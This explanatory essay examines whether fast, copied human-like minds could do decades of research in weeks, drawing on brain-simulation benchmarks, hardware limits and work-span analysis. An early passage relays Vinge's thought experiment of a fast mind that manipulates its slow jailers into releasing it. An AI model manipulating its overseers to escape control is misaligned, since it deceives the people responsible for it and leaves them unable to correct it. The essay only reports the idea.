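# Could a Human-Like Mind on Faster Hardware Do the Work of Many Researchers in Little Time?

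## The thought experiment and what it claims

Discussions of machine intelligence often rely on a thought experiment in which a mind that reasons like a human researcher runs on hardware much faster than a brain. People copy this mind as they would any other software and set the copies to work together on a problem. Those who find the argument persuasive conclude that the copies could do decades of research in weeks. The idea goes back at least to the 1980s, and writers have used it both to forecast very rapid technical progress and to warn of machines that outpace their makers.

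At the upper end, a mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through a year of thinking in about 31.6 seconds, since a year has about 31.6 million seconds. A thousand years would take it about eight hours and 46 minutes.

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Most versions of the thought experiment use an emulation because it settles by stipulation what "human-like" means, which is that the emulation can work out whatever the original person could. The speed-up factor, *s*, is the number of years of thinking that a mind does in one calendar year, where an ordinary human does one. Subjective time is time as the fast mind would count it, or calendar time multiplied by *s*. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011) quotes an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's paper on the ethics of AI, in which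 a mind connected to a video camera and running a thousand times faster than the original brain would see the outside world slow down a thousandfold. Copies, *N*, are instances of a mind that run at the same time, each starting with the same knowledge and skills. A researcher-year is the thinking that one human researcher does in a year of work.

### From duplicate machines to an economy of emulations

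The early version, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), depends on copying and hardly at all on speed. Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, imagined a machine with roughly one human's problem-solving ability in a few fields, especially computer science. The first machine would be expensive to train, but the next would cost little because its owners could copy the first machine's memory into it. He estimated that at most several thousand people were responsible for advancing computer science, and thought that about ten years after the first machine, ten thousand duplicates would roughly equal the whole field.

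He then let the enlarged field improve its own hardware. Write *c* for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with its size at the start counted as 1. Write *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and *R* for the yearly rate of spending on artificial researchers. His two equations are

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

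Spending adds researchers at the going price, and a community twice as large makes computing cheaper twice as fast. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years. Combined, the equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2} + R,$$

and for any positive *R* the community grows to infinity in a finite time. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices, that takes 11.1 years. Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and settled for a community a hundred times its original size within those 11 years. To convey what this would mean, he asked his readers to imagine the previous century's advances, from relativity to large digital computers, all arriving in a single year.

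Eight years later, the symposium paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) applied the speed-up to a single mind. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, described someone locked in a house with only a limited data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity". His argument concerns escape rather than research. He also expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, a doubt that enthusiasts for fast minds tend to leave out. Even so, three weeks at a millionfold speed-up are more than 57,000 subjective years.

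Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described how an accelerated mind might carry out an engineering project. An AI able to predict how proteins fold designs simple molecular machinery, waits for couriers to deliver the materials, and uses this first machinery to build better machinery. He guessed that this would take about a week. At a millionfold speed-up, a week is about 19,000 subjective years, and he allowed that a mind with that long to think might find a quicker way than he could. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had made the scenario up, and an AI that solves protein folding unaided is already somewhat more than a fast human. The scenario still shows why the AI's first goal is equipment that can act as fast as it thinks, since deliveries and chemistry take up nearly all of the week and thinking takes almost none.

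The name "speed superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, Bostrom has an emulation at ten thousand times human speed write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The sums are right: four hours at the lower speed come to about four and a half subjective years, a normal length for a doctorate, though only a doctorate that needs nothing beyond its author's thinking would be finished by evening. Bostrom also describes how a falling teacup would look to the slower of these two minds, taking several hours to reach the carpet. (For a fall of one metre an hour and a quarter is closer.)

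In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016), an economist, imagined a whole society instead of a lone prodigy. His "ems" are brain emulations that compete for jobs. Employers train one and copy it as often as they like, usually in whole teams, and most copies exist only for one short task. A typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. Yudkowsky had already criticized economic models like this in *True Sources of Disagreement*, a blog post of December 2008. He complained that nobody working with them ever allowed for a brain that was enlarged, redesigned or even just sped up, although he thought a millionfold speed-up was physically possible. One reader objected in the comments that Hanson's emulations could run faster than humans.

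*The Age of Em* gives the most detailed picture of a world of fast, copied minds, but Hanson gives their speed only a small part in how quickly that world grows. He expects the em economy to double every few weeks, yet he lists the idea that faster minds bring faster growth among the "myths" about the subject. He attributes the growth to stronger competition, the greater weight of computers in the economy, and especially factories that can produce workers as quickly as they produce machines.

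Hanson is also more cautious than Vinge about how long a mind lasts. He expects an em to become inflexible and lose out to younger ems within a few subjective centuries. At a millionfold speed-up, three subjective centuries take less than three hours. The em's owners could start again from an archived copy, but that copy would lack everything the em had learned since the copy was made.

The speeds in these accounts differ by a factor of a thousand, which matters most when the mind has to wait for something.

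| Speed-up factor | One subjective year takes | A 40-year career takes | A one-week wait feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 15 days | 19 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 35 hours | 190 years |
| 1,000,000 | 31.6 seconds | 21 minutes | 19,000 years |

### Faster, larger, better

Bostrom's book distinguishes speed superintelligence from two other forms. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, much as humans do work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the three forms to becoming a better baker by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

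Bostrom's earlier definition of superintelligence excluded groups. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It expressly left out companies and the scientific community, on the ground that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This is relevant to the thought experiment because a large number of copies is also an organisation, and organisations can be slow even when their members are quick.

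A faster mind and a larger group are only partly interchangeable. According to the guide, a group helps only where people can work on parts of the task side by side, it spends effort on communication, and it cannot produce any single piece of work as fast as one sufficiently fast mind. Someone thinking ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one person would. Groups do bring more varied knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind could, according to the guide, try various approaches one after another. Copies of one person have less of this advantage, at least at first, because they all start out knowing the same things.

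The thought experiment varies speed and numbers but holds quality fixed, for two reasons. The first is that researcher-years measure human thinking and can't be converted into thoughts that no human could have. The second comes from Vinge, who contrasted his weak superhumanity with a "strong" kind that would take more than a faster clock. He asked of a greatly accelerated dog, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" If not, then speed does not directly improve quality, and showing that a researcher is fast does not show that it is brilliant. Speed might still improve quality indirectly. Bostrom holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so they differ in what they can do immediately but not in what they can eventually achieve. A fast researcher might, for instance, design a better mind. But that would be a result of the research,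 and whether the research can be done in little time is still in dispute.

### Three claims in one

"Decades of research in weeks" combines claims about how much thinking is available, what it produces, and when the results arrive.

If *N* copies of a mind each think at *s* times human speed, together they supply *N* × *s* researcher-years per calendar year. Thirty copies at thirty times human speed supply 900 researcher-years a year, or about 52 in three weeks. By this formula, one copy at a thousand times human speed counts the same as a thousand copies at human speed. The two may also cost about the same, since Hanson's chapter *Scales* puts the cost of running an em at nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range. However, the single fast mind might write a doctoral thesis in a day and a half, which a thousand people could hardly do together.

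The claim about yield, which is not true by definition, is that those researcher-years produce as much as the same number of human ones. Solomonoff assumed a strong form of it in his second equation, in which the rate of improvement is strictly proportional to the size of the community. In an afterthought to the paper, he decided that proportionality was too pessimistic. He reasoned that scientists exchange ideas through speech, a very narrow channel, whereas the parts of one large machine would have access to each other in full detail, so multiplying the machine's capacity by *n* should multiply its scientific output by much more than *n*.

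A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that the error runs the other way. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total significant output hardly changed. Others in the discussion attributed the decline to easy discoveries running out. One of them, an experimenter on graphene, said each publishable experiment in his field had been far harder than the last, and doubted that science cut back to its size in the 1700s would keep up its present pace. None of this is published data, and Solomonoff offered an argument rather than a measurement. Still, informed people can dispute whether the yield is more than proportional or close to nothing in a way that nobody can dispute *N* × *s*.

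The claim about arrival is that results come in correspondingly little calendar time. This can fail even when the yield is as high as hoped. Suppose a thousand copies run at a thousand times human speed, which makes a million researcher-years a year, and a problem needs ten researcher-years of thought. The copies can supply that in a little over five minutes. But if the work includes growing a cell culture for a month, the answer will be as good as a human team's but will arrive only after a month. Results can also arrive quickly with a low yield. A thousand copies that all pursue the same line of research may report within minutes but have little more to show than a single copy would.

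The copies can match the output of human researchers only if they can divide the work without much duplication, even though they begin with identical knowledge and habits. They also have to share their findings easily and stay sane, motivated and flexible through subjective years or centuries in which the outside world barely changes. The problems must not get harder faster than the extra thinking can make up for. For the results to arrive early, the hardware has to run that many copies at that speed simultaneously. Any long chain of steps that must be done in order has to be fast enough after the speed-up, and messages between the copies must not take long by the copies' own clocks. Experiments, computations, deliveries and human decisions must also speed up or play only a small part. Where they do neither, the existing evidence must be enough for the copies to finish the work by thought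 alone.

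## How fast such a mind could run, and in how many copies

The usual case for very fast minds compares the parts of brains with the parts of computers. Bostrom makes this comparison in *Superintelligence*, in a list of machine advantages that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct at 120 metres a second or less. Light travels at 300,000 kilometres a second, 2.5 million times as fast. Both ratios are larger than the millionfold speed-up that Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about.

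But neither ratio measures how fast a mind would think, because a processor core completes only one or a few operations per tick, and a moment of thought takes an enormous number. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a blog post written when the H100 was Nvidia's newest machine-learning chip, puts the brain's work at the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second. A single processor that completed one operation per tick would need 500,000 seconds, nearly six days, to do one second of the brain's work.

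Real machines make up the difference by doing many operations at once, which causes delays much longer than a tick. The post gives figures for the A100, an older Nvidia chip. Fetching data from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The basic operation of neural networks is matrix multiplication. Even a small one takes at least 4.5 microseconds, which is more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to use the whole chip takes about 100 microseconds.

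### The hundred-step argument

Slow neurons also limit how many steps the brain can do in sequence in a given time. Each neuron in a chain has to wait for the one before it, so Bostrom concludes that anything a brain does in under a second takes not much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. People recognise a face or grasp a sentence in under a second, so they must do it in a small number of stages, with a vast number of neurons working at once.

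This helps the case for fast minds. More hardware can do the work within a stage side by side, but it can't remove the stages themselves, and a hundred is not many. If a second of thought consists of a hundred stages of ten milliseconds each, and a machine has enough hardware to do all of a stage's work at once, then

$$s_{\max} = \frac{10\ \text{ms}}{\text{machine's time for one stage}}.$$

The answer depends entirely on what counts as a realistic time for one stage.

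| Time for one stage | Where the figure comes from | A hundred stages | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nanoseconds | one tick at 2 GHz | 50 nanoseconds | 20,000,000 |
| 5.7 nanoseconds | ten ticks of an H100 | 0.57 microseconds | 1,750,000 |
| 4.5 microseconds | shortest matrix multiplication on an A100 | 0.45 milliseconds | 2,200 |
| 100 microseconds | matrix multiplication that keeps an A100 busy | 10 milliseconds | 100 |

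The ten-tick figure comes from a reply to the post by an engineer who works on AI chips. The engineer proposed giving every connection in a neural network its own multiplier, so that no part of the network has to wait for a free circuit. A network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as one H100 has. Another reader objected that a single chip with $10^{15}$ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and that light would take so long to cross it that the chip's common clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip. About 10,000 smaller chips with optical links could each keep a fast clock, and signals between them would take more ticks. This keeps the clock rate high, but a stage that has to wait for those signals still takes longer, and the time per stage limits the speed-up.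 The engineer also doubted that anyone would build such a machine, since the same silicon is more profitable when slower systems share it.

An emulation would need more sequential steps than the hundred the brain takes each second, because it has to reproduce the continuously changing voltages of neurons. Simulators usually update these voltages at intervals of at most 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, so each second of brain activity requires at least 10,000 sequential updates. A machine that did the brain's job in some other way might need only a hundred.

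### What sets the speed of an emulation

Researchers have been competing for years to run one model of a network of neurons as fast as possible. The model represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) reviewed the contest in *Constructive community race*. When the model appeared in 2014, simulating one second of brain activity took several minutes. By 2023, a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran it at 20 times real time. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) raised the record to 22.7 times in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*.

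In each time step, the processors first update their own neurons and record which have fired. They then send one another lists of these signals, called spikes. Each processor looks up which of its neurons a spike reaches and adds the strength of each connection to a running total for the moment the spike is due to arrive. Arithmetic takes little of this time, and in the record run, updating the neurons was the smallest part of the work. The lookups are harder because ten seconds of activity in the model involve about 2.5 million spikes but 9.6 billion deliveries, scattered across memory. Conventional processors spend most of their time waiting for this data. Schöfmann and colleagues gained their speed by using chips that keep memory beside each of their many small cores.

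They also found that more hardware can slow a simulation down. The model needed at least four chips to fit, and four ran it at 22.7 times real time. With eight chips, the best speed fell to 15.6 times real time.

At a speed-up factor of *s*, a machine has 100/*s* microseconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step of the emulation. At a factor of 100, it has one microsecond. Senk and colleagues point out that a modern network link uses about half of that before any data arrives, and an older link takes five microseconds. Graphics chips also take at least 2.5 microseconds to start each new piece of code. One popular simulator does this four times per step, which alone limits it to about ten times real time. At a factor of a million, the machine would have 0.1 nanoseconds per step, a fifth of one clock cycle on a 2 GHz processor, so no number of such processors could run an emulation at that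 speed with that step length.

Signal delays in the brain itself make up for some of this time. Because a spike takes time to travel along an axon, the sending processor doesn't have to deliver it at once, and processors can work independently for as long as the shortest such delay in the network. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used this in a simulation of a whole human brain. Messages between processors were due 76 time steps later on average, so the program could send many of them while it was still computing. However, some were due on the next step, and these limited the simulation's speed.

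BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, avoids the need for steps by giving each neuron its own analogue circuit, whose voltage behaves like a neuron's but changes much faster. It runs at 10,000 times real time, which is the best evidence so far that brain-like hardware could reach the speeds Hanson and Bostrom describe. So far, only a scaled-down version of the benchmark fits on it. Each second-generation chip holds 131,072 synapses, so Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the full benchmark would need more than 2,000 chips. A human brain with 100 trillion synapses would need about 760 million, all exchanging signals at 10,000 times the brain's pace.

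Physics allows much faster machines than these. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) puts current computers about five orders of magnitude below the hard limit on switching speed in ordinary matter. That limit is near $10^{15}$ changes of state a second, where the energy involved starts to break the bonds between atoms. Semiconductor and optical switches that work in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second, already exist. Signals between the parts can speed up far less because they already travel at close to the speed of light, so the only way to shorten delays is to make the machine smaller.

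Bostrom calculates that if a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a mind running at human speed and back within ten milliseconds, a biological brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be about a thousand kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet. A faster mind has less time for each round trip, so its maximum width shrinks in proportion, to about a kilometre at a thousand times human speed and about a metre at a million times. A large data centre could house the first, but the second would require fitting the hardware for an entire emulated brain into a space the size of a cupboard and removing the heat it produces.

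### The largest brain simulations

The 22.7-fold record comes from simulating a piece of cortex with less than a millionth of the neurons in a human brain. Larger simulations run much more slowly, and the published ones differ so much in detail that their speeds are hard to compare.

In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced that it and the Allen Institute in Seattle had simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It divides each neuron into many interacting compartments, whereas the benchmark treats a neuron as a single point. According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

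CerebroSim has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, as many as the human brain. It ran on 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. It again treats each neuron as a point, and the connections between neurons don't change, so the model can't learn. Feng and colleagues report computing times of just under 49 minutes but not how much brain activity they simulated in that time, so the simulation has no published speed-up factor.

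| Simulation | Neurons | Detail | Speed against real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS | scaled-down benchmark | analogue circuits | 10,000 times faster |
| Schöfmann and colleagues, cortex benchmark | 77,000 | point neurons | 22.7 times faster |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | nearly 10 million | many compartments each | about 32 times slower |
| CerebroSim, human brain | 86 billion | point neurons, no learning | not published |

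Both large simulations used only a small part of their machines' processing power. LineShine's 18,432 nodes can in principle do about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second, and CerebroSim sustained $2.4 \times 10^{16}$, or 1.1 percent. For the mouse cortex simulation, Feng and colleagues cite an estimated $7.3 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, about 2 percent of Fugaku's capacity, which GeekWire gives as more than $4 \times 10^{17}$. This fits the view of Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

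None of these programs is an emulation in the sense of the thought experiment. CerebroSim takes the broad pattern of wiring from brain scans and fills in individual synapses at random. To save memory, it can discard these synapses and regenerate the same ones from a formula whenever a spike needs them. This wouldn't work for a particular person's brain, because what the person knows is stored in their specific synapses. Neuroscientists are also far from mapping every synapse in a human brain. The largest piece mapped in that detail measures about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The simulations therefore help estimate how much computing power an emulation would need, but they are little help in predicting when anyone could make one.

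### What speed costs

Hanson's rough proportionality between an emulation's cost and its speed holds only up to what he calls the "top cheap" speed, beyond which each further increase costs more than the last. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains the proportionality with two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, which costs about twice as much. But she needs no more memory, since her brain has the same contents. Slowing an emulation down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson's middle estimate is that this happens at a ten-billionth of human speed. His range runs from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth, which reflects the uncertainty in the underlying figures for the brain.

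One objection to running such a mind very fast is that faster chips use more energy per operation. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to $V^2 f$, where *V* is the voltage and *f* the clock rate, and higher clock rates generally need higher voltages. If voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, doubling the clock rate takes eight times the power. The chip does only twice as much work in the same time, so each operation, and each subjective year, takes four times as much energy.

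Hanson's claim that cost is proportional to speed can still hold as long as the speed comes from using more chips, not from driving the same chips harder. In two of the studies that Senk and colleagues compare, adding machines sped up the cortex benchmark but also raised the energy used to deliver each spike. In one, going from three machines to twelve made the simulation 1.9 times as fast but took 71 percent more energy per delivery. In the other, going from one machine to two made it 26 percent faster but took 45 percent more energy per delivery. If cost were proportional to speed, the energy per delivery would have stayed the same. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four chips to eight, the simulation slowed down. For this model on this hardware, cost stops being proportional to speed below the speeds people already reach.

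Between 2018 and 2023, better chips and programs made the benchmark run about a hundred times faster and use about a hundred times less energy per delivery. Senk and colleagues think specialised hardware with smaller transistors could plausibly reach a hundred times real time, but that conventional chips will struggle to reach even ten times without better algorithms. The field hopes to reach the hundredfold speed for a square millimetre of cortex. The speeds in the thought experiment start about ten times higher and apply to a whole brain.

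Energy alone would make such a mind expensive to run. The record run used 13 billionths of a joule to deliver one spike to one neuron. By the estimates in Senk and colleagues' review, that is between about 17,000 and 700,000 times what biology needs. If 100 trillion synapses each carried a little over three spikes a second, the average rate in the benchmark, an emulation at human speed would draw about 4 megawatts at the same efficiency, compared with 20 watts for a brain. At a thousand times human speed, it would draw about 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations, if Hanson's proportionality holds up to that speed.

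### Language models

The speed of existing AI systems that reason in words is limited by different things than the speed of emulations. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each choice depends on everything written so far. For each token, it must also run its layers in order. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* assumes a hundred layers with two matrix multiplications each. At 100 microseconds per multiplication, a token takes 20 milliseconds, so the model writes 50 tokens a second.

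That estimate is for A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020, and higher speeds are possible. Smaller multiplications finish sooner but leave part of the chip idle, so a provider can run a model faster by using its hardware less efficiently. A model with fewer layers is also faster, though usually worse.

Memory imposes a second limit. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, or at least the part of them that this token uses. If the weights take up *W* bytes and the hardware reads *B* bytes a second, one copy of the model can't write more than *B*/*W* tokens a second. The chips can use each weight for many copies once they have read it, which makes additional copies cheap. But each copy also has its own record of the text it is working on, and the chips have to read that too. With *K* bytes of such records per copy, and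 leaving aside arithmetic and signals between chips, *N* copies each write at most

$$\frac{B}{W + NK}$$

tokens a second. Take weights of 400 gigabytes, records of 4 gigabytes per copy, and hardware that reads 100 terabytes a second. A single copy could write about 250 tokens a second. A hundred copies on the same hardware could write 125 each, or 12,500 in total. Each copy is half as fast, and together they produce fifty times as much. With more copies the bargain gets worse, because the records come to outweigh the weights, and eventually arithmetic becomes the limit instead.

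Brain emulations could not share memory in this way for long. Two copies of an emulated researcher would start with the same synapses, but they would learn different things, and learning changes synapses. Each copy would soon need most of a brain's worth of memory to itself.

In the discussion of the post, one participant equates a language model's 50 tokens a second with about 20 words a second. People speak at about two and a half words a second, read at about four, and type at perhaps one. So even on this old estimate, a model writes eight times as fast as a person talks and five times as fast as a person reads. The post itself calls 50 tokens a second "not too far from human reading speed", which overstates how fast people read. A system that wrote 1,000 tokens a second would be 160 times as fast as speech.

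There is no agreed way to measure the speed of thought in words. A mathematician may see at a glance that an approach will fail, while a model may write several pages before it reaches the same conclusion, in which case writing faster gives it no advantage. The post compares amounts of computation instead. The large models of its day used between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ operations to produce one token, so hardware with the brain's estimated capacity could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The post concludes that, by this measure, the models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

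Some readers disagreed. One wrote that whenever a machine has managed a task at all, it has done the task "far far faster" than humans. The reply was that the margin varies widely between tasks. Computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do, but at 50 tokens a second they write only about twenty times as fast. Chess is also a counterexample. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers needed far more time to think than the best humans did to play as well, and matching Kasparov at normal speed took a supercomputer, Deep Blue. The first machines to do a researcher's work could likewise be slow at it. Tokens per second are a poor guide to the speed-up factor that matters to the thought experiment, which is the time a good human researcher needs for a piece of research divided by the time a language model needs for work of the same quality.

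### Working hours

Some published speed-ups also include the gain from working around the clock. A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A mind that thinks at human speed but never stops would therefore do about 4.4 working years each year. A published speed-up of 50 might describe a mind that thinks only about 11 times as fast as a person and takes no time off.

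Keeping the two factors separate is better because they don't apply to the same minds. A language model needs no rest, but a faithful emulation gets tired after a long day and needs to sleep. At a thousand times human speed, though, eight hours of sleep take 29 seconds. The factor of 4.4 also assumes that human researchers do no useful thinking outside working hours, which many of them would dispute.

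### Trading speed for copies

With a fixed amount of hardware, faster minds mean fewer of them. If a machine can do *C* operations a second, and one mind at human speed needs *c*, then

$$s \times N = \frac{C}{c}.$$

LineShine's 22,680 nodes have a combined rated capacity of about $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second. If a brain needs $10^{15}$ operations a second, the machine could run one mind at 2,700 times human speed, 27 minds at 100 times human speed, or 2,700 minds at human speed.

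An emulation's possible speed and number of copies depend on the estimate of the brain's computing needs, which varies with how much detail the emulation requires. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million operations a second, a range that covers both single-point and five-compartment models. If human neurons need the same, a brain's 86 billion neurons take between $2.6 \times 10^{16}$ and $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku suggests a much higher figure for fine detail. If its reported computing rate and its speed of 32 seconds of computing per simulated second describe the same run, it used about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second, which would come to about $2 \times 10^{21}$ for a human brain. The last column of the table assumes that the emulation, like CerebroSim,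 achieves only 1.1 percent of the machine's rated capacity.

| Operations a second for one human-speed mind | *s* × *N* at full capacity | *s* × *N* at 1.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ (blog post's estimate for the brain) | 2,700 | 30 |
| $2.6 \times 10^{16}$ (point neurons) | 100 | 1.2 |
| $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ (five compartments) | 8 | 0.09 |
| $2 \times 10^{21}$ (detail of the mouse cortex model) | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

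Thirty copies running at thirty times human speed could do about 52 researcher-years of work in three weeks. They would need 900 times the computing power of one copy running at human speed. One of the world's largest computers could supply that only if the lowest estimate is right and the program uses at least a third of the machine's rated capacity. Under the same estimate, a program only as efficient as CerebroSim would need thirty such computers.

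An owner also cannot choose freely between speed and copies, because memory limits the number of copies and signal delay limits their speed. At the 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues assume, a human brain takes up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory, enough for five to ten minds, however slowly they run. A signal takes about a microsecond to get from one of its nodes to the next. If every 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation has to wait for one such signal, no mind on the machine can run at much more than ninety times human speed. Ten minds at that speed are equivalent to 900 at human speed, a third of the formula's result at the lowest estimate.

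Sandberg used past growth in computing per dollar to fit curves that eventually level off, and found a 95 percent probability that computing per dollar will grow by at least another factor of 100,000. Much of that growth would come from more processors working in parallel, which would make it far easier to run more copies of a mind than to run one faster. An owner might still pay more for a faster mind, because some research consists of steps that cannot be divided among copies.

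## Research steps that must come one after another

Some steps in a research project need the results of others. For example, three people can survey three different regions at the same time, each taking two years, but nobody can start the year's work of comparing the surveys until all three are finished. The project takes seven researcher-years of work and lasts at least three years, however many people join it.

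Total work, *W*, is all the researcher-years a project needs, added up, which is seven in this case. Serial depth, *D*, is the researcher-years on the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Here it is three. Computer scientists use the same two quantities for programs that run on many processors at once. Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, calls them work and span and shows how they limit a program's running time. With people in place of processors, a well-run team of *N* people at human speed finishes in a time *T*, where

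$$\max\left(\frac{W}{N},\ D\right) \le T \le \frac{W}{N} + D.$$

No team can finish sooner than the lower limit, because *N* people can't do more than *N* researcher-years of work in a year, and each step on the longest chain has to wait for the one before it. The upper limit holds for any team in which nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start. Stony Brook University's *CSE613 lecture 5* credits this result to Graham in 1968 and Brent in 1974. To prove it, we can divide the project into one-day tasks. On some days at least *N* tasks are ready, so the team completes *N* of them. There are at most *W*/*N* such days before the work runs out. On every other day the team completes all the tasks that are ready, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one day, so there are at most *D* of these days.

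Minds that think *s* times as fast finish every step in 1/*s* of the time, so both limits shrink by a factor of *s*.

A project with 1,000 researcher-years of total work and a serial depth of 10 years would take a thousand people at human speed between 10 and 11 years. Each person would have a year's work on average, so they would spend about nine-tenths of the time waiting for one another. One mind at a thousand times human speed would finish the project in one year, and a thousand such minds would finish it in about four days.

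Adding people speeds this project up a lot at first. Ten people finish at least nine times as fast as one person, and a hundred finish at least fifty times as fast. But no number of people can finish more than a hundred times as fast, because *W*/*D* is 100.

Serial depth also sets a minimum speed for doing decades of research in weeks. Thirty copies at thirty times human speed supply 52 researcher-years in three weeks, but each copy lives through only 1.7 subjective years, so they can't finish any project with a serial depth of more than 1.7 researcher-years. Adding more copies at the same speed would not help. To finish a ten-year chain of steps in three weeks, a mind must run at least 174 times as fast as a human. On the supercomputer LineShine, where signal delays would limit an emulation to about ninety times human speed, the chain would take at least 41 days.

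All of these calculations assume that sharing results takes no time or effort, that any mind can do any step, and that every step consists of thinking, with no waiting for cell cultures or deliveries. They also assume that the team knows which steps the project needs. The team can take up steps as they become ready, so it doesn't need to know the whole network at the start. But researchers spend a lot of time on steps that lead nowhere, and these add to the total work. If people try approaches one at a time, dead ends also lengthen the chain. Suppose a problem has four possible solutions and each takes two years to test. If one person tests them in turn and only the last works, finding it takes eight years. Four people testing one each would find it in two.

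### One fast mind against many slow ones

Under the same assumptions, one mind at a thousand times human speed never takes longer than a thousand people, because it can switch between their tasks and finish all of them in the same time. The thousand people can't always match the fast mind, because when they need one person's result before they can continue, the other 999 can't speed that person up.

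This affects how an owner should divide a fixed amount of hardware. If the speed-up factor times the number of copies must equal 1,000, the project with *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10 takes the following times.

| Copies | Speed-up factor | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 year |
| 10 | 100 | 1 to 1.1 years |
| 100 | 10 | 1 to 2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 to 11 years |

The owner loses little or nothing by trading speed for more copies, up to a hundred copies. Beyond that, each doubling of the number of copies doubles the shortest possible time. This limit of a hundred is again *W*/*D*, so an owner who knew the ratio would know how far to take the trade.

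People can shorten a chain of steps by guessing ahead, but the number of people needed roughly doubles with each added step. Suppose a project has ten one-year steps, and each step answers a yes-or-no question that determines the next step. While one person works on the first step, two others can start on the second, one assuming the answer will be yes and the other assuming it will be no. Four more can start on the third step, and so on. With 1,023 people, the group can finish in one year, though it will use the work of only ten of them. With twenty steps, it would need more than a million people. The method also works only if someone can list the possible answers in advance, which is often impossible in research.

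The formula leaves out some disadvantages of a single fast mind. A thousand specialists know far more between them than any one person does, so the fast mind has to learn their fields first. Suppose the project draws on a hundred specialities and each takes a person five years to learn. That adds 500 researcher-years, and the fast mind finishes in a year and a half instead of a year. It would have to learn 1,800 specialities to take as long as the thousand people.

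If each of the thousand specialists needs a year to understand the problem, that takes a thousand researcher-years in total and delays the group's results by a year. The fast mind has to understand the problem only once, which takes it about nine hours.

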